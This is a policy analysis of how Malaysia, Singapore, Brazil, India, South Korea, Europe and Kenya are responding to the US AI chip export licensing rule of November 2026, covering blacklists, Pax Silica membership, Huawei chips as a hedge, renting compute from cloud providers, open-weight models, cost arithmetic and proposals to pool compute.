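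After the US blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia's trade ministry arranged for data centre operators to be told not to host them, lease them space or provide them services. The blacklist mainly stops suppliers from sending goods to these companies, so Malaysia's instruction went further by denying them a place in Malaysia to run the chips they already had.

Enforcing any of this will be difficult, because Malaysia's government doesn't know where the chips are. Johari told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked Washington for a list of buyers. His ministry also lacks details of operators' Chinese customers. Most operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and those that only provide the building and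 power may not know who is using the servers.

Estimates of Malaysia's exposure vary widely. Industry and government sources told The Straits Times (*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*) that ByteDance leases about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor, the state with most of the country's data centres. But a source familiar with the operator DayOne said that TikTok, ByteDance's app, accounts for less than 40% of DayOne's bookings and uses ordinary processors there, not AI chips. If that is typical of ByteDance's leases in Johor, the rule will affect far less than 90% of the state's capacity.

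The planned disclosure law would help Malaysia, but it would cover only chips under US export controls. Data centres wouldn't have to declare Huawei chips or weaker Nvidia cards, so Malaysia would learn more about its compliance with American rules than about how much compute it has.

The first effect of the limits has been uncertainty. A bank executive in Kuala Lumpur said his bank had put new data centre deals on hold and expected the rules to become clearer in three to six months. DayOne and the Australian company Firmus postponed listing their shares, though they may have had other reasons. A former project manager thought that up to half of the future capacity that operators in Southeast Asia have signed for might never be built. But he also said some of that capacity was speculative anyway, because operators had reserved electricity ahead of demand.

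The limits should have only a small effect on Malaysia's economy as a whole. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* describes a worst case from the Malaysian bank CIMB, in which data centres suffer six months of disruption and companies postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. That would lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, compared with growth of 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. The effect is much smaller than data centres' share of investment would suggest, partly because they spend heavily on imported chips, which add little to Malaysia's output.

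Thailand and Indonesia face the same licence requirement. *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*, in The Straits Times, quotes an analyst at the brokerage CGS International who expects slower AI investment into 2027, particularly in Malaysia and Thailand, while investors wait to see how licensing works. Indonesia has also acted against a company that Washington suspects. Its police had already raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026.

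### What does joining Pax Silica get a country?

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It began in December 2025 with seven countries: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. India signed in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026). Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that the European Commission, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands had joined by June. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August.

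Joining Pax Silica requires little of a government. *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (Ng, 2025) describes the founding declaration as non-binding. A computing professor in Singapore told Fortune (2025) that membership would give the country a place in talks about chip production, some protection against supply shocks and access to the latest AI technology.

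On 15 November 2026, Singapore and eight other participants joined the United States in signing a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints it. The signatories reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing their policies to protect sensitive technology, and they plan working groups on subjects such as supply chain security. The declaration mentions "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but contains no promise of chips or licence exemptions.

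The next day, BIS named Singapore as a country with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

| Country | Part in Pax Silica | Access to US AI chips, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Founder, signed in San Francisco | No licence needed because of the destination |
| India | Joined February 2026, signed in San Francisco | No licence needed because of the destination, as before it joined |
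| Singapore | Founder, signed in San Francisco | Licence needed since November 2026, unless the recipient is American |
| United Arab Emirates | Joined early 2026, signed in San Francisco | Listed buyers exempt since July 2026 |
| Qatar | Signed in San Francisco | US commitment to authorise up to 300,000 chips |
| Brazil | Outside | Licence needed since November 2026, unless the recipient is American |

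Qatar's agreement came eight days after it signed in San Francisco, but Qatar had also offered security conditions and a large economic partnership. BIS attributed the Emirates' special status to military cooperation. Singapore's case shows that membership isn't enough to keep a country off the list. Membership may still help when BIS reviews individual licences, since it considers, among other criteria, how well a country cooperates on enforcement.

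### Building at home on American chips

The European Union, India and South Korea are trying to get more compute on their own soil. Most of their companies can import American AI chips without a licence, so this isn't a response to an existing limit. But a government that watched the United States draw up the AI Diffusion Rule, or withdraw Anthropic's models in June 2026, has reason to want chips in place before the next restriction.

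Europe's main public project is the AI gigafactory, a data centre with about 100,000 advanced chips that companies and researchers from several countries could use. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five of them. As of mid-2026 nobody had begun construction.

The longer the gigafactories are delayed, the less they would add to Europe's share of the world's compute. If all five used chips as fast as the GB300's processor, they would have 1.25 million H100-equivalents. That equals about 6% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but would be only 1% by the end of 2027 if the total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year.

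Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI, includes private projects too. It estimates that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute and that European capacity will grow from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. Because the rest of the world is also building, Europe's share would rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall back to just over 5%. The forecast assumes that companies will complete most of the projects they have announced, which may be optimistic.

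Under a more ambitious policy, Europe would aim for 15% of the world's compute in 2031. With a world total of about 370 gigawatts, that means:

0.15 × 370 = 55.5 gigawatts

This is nearly 35 gigawatts more than under existing plans. Chip factories are already running near capacity, so Europe's gain would have to come from other regions. Europe 2031 expects about nine percentage points of it to come from the United States. Europe could attract American companies to build there, or use its position in the supply chain to bargain for chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, which gives Europe leverage that Malaysia and Brazil don't have.

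India has concentrated on making compute cheap. By late 2025 its government had arranged access to about 38,000 AI chips, which start-ups and researchers could rent for around 65 rupees (about 75 US cents) an hour. OpenAI paid about $1.80 an hour for each H100-equivalent in 2025, though India's pool also contains weaker chips. A subsidy like this helps universities that couldn't otherwise afford to experiment, but it does little to raise India's share of the world's compute. Even if every chip matched an H100, the pool would have been only about 0.2% of the total at the end of 2025.

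Private companies have announced three much larger sites in India, one of 3 gigawatts and two of 1 gigawatt each. At OpenAI's average of 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the combined 5 gigawatts could run 4.5 million H100-equivalents, over a hundred times the subsidised pool. Most of India's future compute will therefore depend on whether these companies build the sites.

South Korea made the largest single commitment. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that the country's government and companies would deploy more than 260,000 Nvidia chips, including up to 50,000 for the government and 60,000 for the internet company Naver. If 260,000 chips were all as fast as a GB300 processor, they would have the computing power of 650,000 H100s and need about 0.7 gigawatts of electricity. The plan covers several years, so the total doesn't show how many chips are already in South Korean data centres.

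South Korea's chip order is better evidence of how an ally behaves without limits than of how countries react to them, because South Korea would have been exempt from the AI Diffusion Rule's limits and isn't on the November 2026 list. Two of its companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, also make the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia needs. The industrial companies Samsung, SK and Hyundai each planned to take up to 50,000 chips, so most of the chips would be for Korean firms' own use rather than foreign tenants.

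### Brazil shops in both markets

In August 2026 Brazil's government invited bids for a R$959 million supercomputer to train AI models. The specification in effect limits the choice to Nvidia and AMD, according to C-Level Folha's *Compra de supercomputador de IA por Lula dependerá de aval* (2026). Three months later, BIS put Brazil on its list, so the government now needs US permission to complete the purchase.

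At five to six reais to the dollar, the budget is $160 million to $190 million. That would buy 9,000 to 11,000 H100-equivalents if all of it went on servers at the average price in the Supermicro case, $17,700 each. The machine would be large for Brazilian researchers but would need only about 12 megawatts.

Bjorn Beam of the consultancy Arcano Research expects the White House to approve the sale to Brazil but to ask for concessions. The State, Defense and Energy departments can review the application, and a dispute between them could go to the president. A government has a good case if it wants the chips for a research machine with clear limits on who may use it. But Brazil also has a contract with Huawei, which offered to transfer technology. Alcides Peron, a professor of international relations, thinks Brazil will have to explain that contract to the Americans.

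Brazil is also close to buying Huawei's AI chips. In November 2025 Serpro, a state company that runs many of the government's computer systems, tested Huawei's Ascend chips and measured how much it would cost to adapt its software to them. Serpro was satisfied and is negotiating a first delivery, according to Veja's *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial*. As of early December 2026 there was no date for installing them.

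Serpro plans to keep buying from Nvidia, its supplier since 2019, and to test chips from two other manufacturers. It tested Huawei's chips a year before BIS listed Brazil, so the new rule can't have prompted those tests. Huawei's presence in Brazil may instead have helped prompt the listing. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) reports that the US listed Brazil because of its fast-growing data centre industry and Huawei's cloud operations there.

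A Chinese supplier gives Brazil a fallback but could make American licences harder to get. BIS will weigh Brazil's cooperation with the United States, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026), so a small Huawei order that protects a few government systems might put a much larger supply of American chips at risk. Brazil can limit that risk by keeping the Huawei and Nvidia systems separate and letting American officials verify who uses the Nvidia machine.

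Brazil's private data centres face limited grid capacity as well as US licensing, and faster licences wouldn't solve the grid problem. JC's *Desejando direcionar até 10% do consumo de energia para data centers projetados* (2026) reports that developers asked for 20.7 gigawatts of grid access between January 2025 and October 2026. The grid operator approved 123 of the 159 requests, for 14.2 gigawatts. Brazil then admitted 65 projects to a new joint application round in 2026, but 58 of them dropped out after seeing how much grid capacity was available.

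The new rule mainly affects who builds data centres, because American cloud companies are exempt from the licence requirement. ABES, an association of about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, calls this unequal competition. Brazil's government has set up a task force to measure the effects, and has until 19 January 2027 to ask BIS for changes through the public comment process.

### Renting compute and downloading models

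A Brazilian company can most easily avoid the licence requirement by renting chips from an American cloud provider. The limits on remote access don't apply to Brazilian customers, so a bank in São Paulo can use Amazon's chips in Brazil or Portugal without asking BIS for a licence.

This solves a shortage of compute but increases dependence on American companies. The bank could hedge against that by building its service around an open-weight model. Once it has downloaded the model, it can switch cloud providers far more easily than if it relied on one company's closed model. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a customer can run Chinese software on American chips, which wouldn't show up in either country's chip sales figures.

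Open-weight models are probably the most common form of hedging, because downloading one requires no export licence and sometimes no new hardware. Charu Chanana, a strategist at the Danish bank Saxo, told The Straits Times that cheap Chinese models have gained users around the world, including American businesses. She also said Chinese developers increasingly fear American restrictions on these models. Such restrictions could deter companies with American customers from using new versions.

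Chinese chips are a much less common hedge. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Huawei chips, and her office withdrew the remarks the next day. Serpro's negotiations have gone further, and it has finished its tests, but it hasn't received a shipment either. Huawei can't meet demand in China, so foreign buyers might have to wait.

### When price and power are the limit

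Kenya has very few AI chips because it struggles to pay for them, power them and find enough work for them. American licences aren't the reason, since Kenya is in none of the country groups for which chip sales require one. Even under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Kenyan university could have bought up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

Suppose that the university pays $17,700 per H100-equivalent, uses it for five years and pays 15 US cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. With 1.1 kilowatts of continuous power, each H100-equivalent costs:

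$17,700 ÷ 5 + 1.1 × 8,760 × $0.15 ≈ $5,000 a year

Renting at OpenAI's price of about $1.83 an hour would cost as much as owning the chips if researchers used them for about 2,700 hours a year, or 31% of the time. Below that, renting is cheaper. If electricity costs twice as much, the break-even point rises to 40%, and paying for staff, a building and interest would raise it further. The university would probably pay more than OpenAI to rent, which would lower the break-even point. A small group of researchers working office hours might never reach it.

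Grid capacity limits large data centres. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya that would start at 100 megawatts and could grow to 1 gigawatt. Kenya's highest electricity demand in early 2025 was about 2.3 gigawatts, so the full site would need power equal to more than 40% of that peak. Cheaper finance and a new power station would help Kenya more than any change to US export rules.

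### Could middle powers pool their compute?

Countries that each have too little compute could share it. The EU's gigafactories are the most developed attempt. Several countries would contribute to sites that each might be unable to fill alone. A proposal in Southeast Asia would pool bargaining power rather than chips. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, has suggested that governments coordinate their response to Washington and use a regional agreement on the digital economy to argue for their data centres.

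A wider group could have a useful amount of compute. Europe 2031 lists very large announced sites that total 5 gigawatts in India, 4 in South Korea, 3.6 in Canada and 2.5 in Brazil. Adding Europe's forecast gives:

5 + 4 + 3.6 + 2.5 + 21 ≈ 36 gigawatts

That would be about 10% of the world's AI compute in 2031, if companies build everything. For comparison, the five US hyperscalers owned an average of 14% each at the end of 2025. The middle powers could train a strong model together, but only if they set aside a large part of their compute for it. American companies with their own plans would own much of that compute.

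Export law allows countries to share data centres. If India and Brazil jointly paid for a data centre in India, Brazilian researchers could use it over the internet without importing chips into Brazil. The supplier would still need to check who owned the site and whether Chinese companies would use it.

The politics of pooling are harder, because every country will want its own hospitals and defence ministry to come first in a shortage, and the host can cut the others off. The members could agree shares in advance and keep copies of any jointly trained model at home, so they would still have it after a dispute. Pooling would make up for each member being too small on its own, but they would still need new American chips each year, and Washington could refuse all of them.

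### Closer to Washington, for now

Since November, the most visible change has been greater cooperation with Washington. Singapore has offered inspections, and Malaysia has told operators to refuse blacklisted companies. Neither has announced a switch to Chinese chips. But Singapore was already investigating Megaspeed in early 2025, and Malaysia tightened its controls on exporting American AI chips that July, so the rule may have sped up their cooperation rather than started it. The Nvidia scandal, which broke eight days before BIS announced the rule, gave both governments another reason to look strict.

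Public statements by countries that want US chips are weak evidence of what they will do later, because a government whose companies are about to apply for licences has good reason to sound cooperative, whatever it is planning. Malaysia's data centre bill has not yet reached Parliament.

It is similarly hard to tell why countries have not moved towards Beijing. They may prefer American chips, or they may have no alternative while Huawei is short of chips. They could respond very differently to the same restrictions if Huawei had hundreds of thousands of chips to export. Brazil is the best current test because it has already tested Ascend chips. If Serpro placed a large order after BIS refused or delayed approval for the supercomputer, that would be fairly good evidence that the limits had pushed Brazil towards Huawei. A small order on its existing schedule would not be.

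There is even less sign of strict self-reliance. Europe, India and South Korea want more control over compute, but their largest projects mostly rely on American chips. The November rule could reduce local ownership in the five listed countries, because it gives American cloud companies an easier way to import chips.

Comparing Brazil with Chile over the next year could help separate the effects of the new licence requirement from those of the wider AI market, because both countries want data centres but only Brazil faces the requirement. If investment slows in both, the cause is more likely to be power, finance or demand. If Brazilian-owned projects stall while American-owned projects in Brazil and projects in Chile continue, the licence requirement would be the most likely cause. Investors will start to learn more around the licensing deadline of 17 February.
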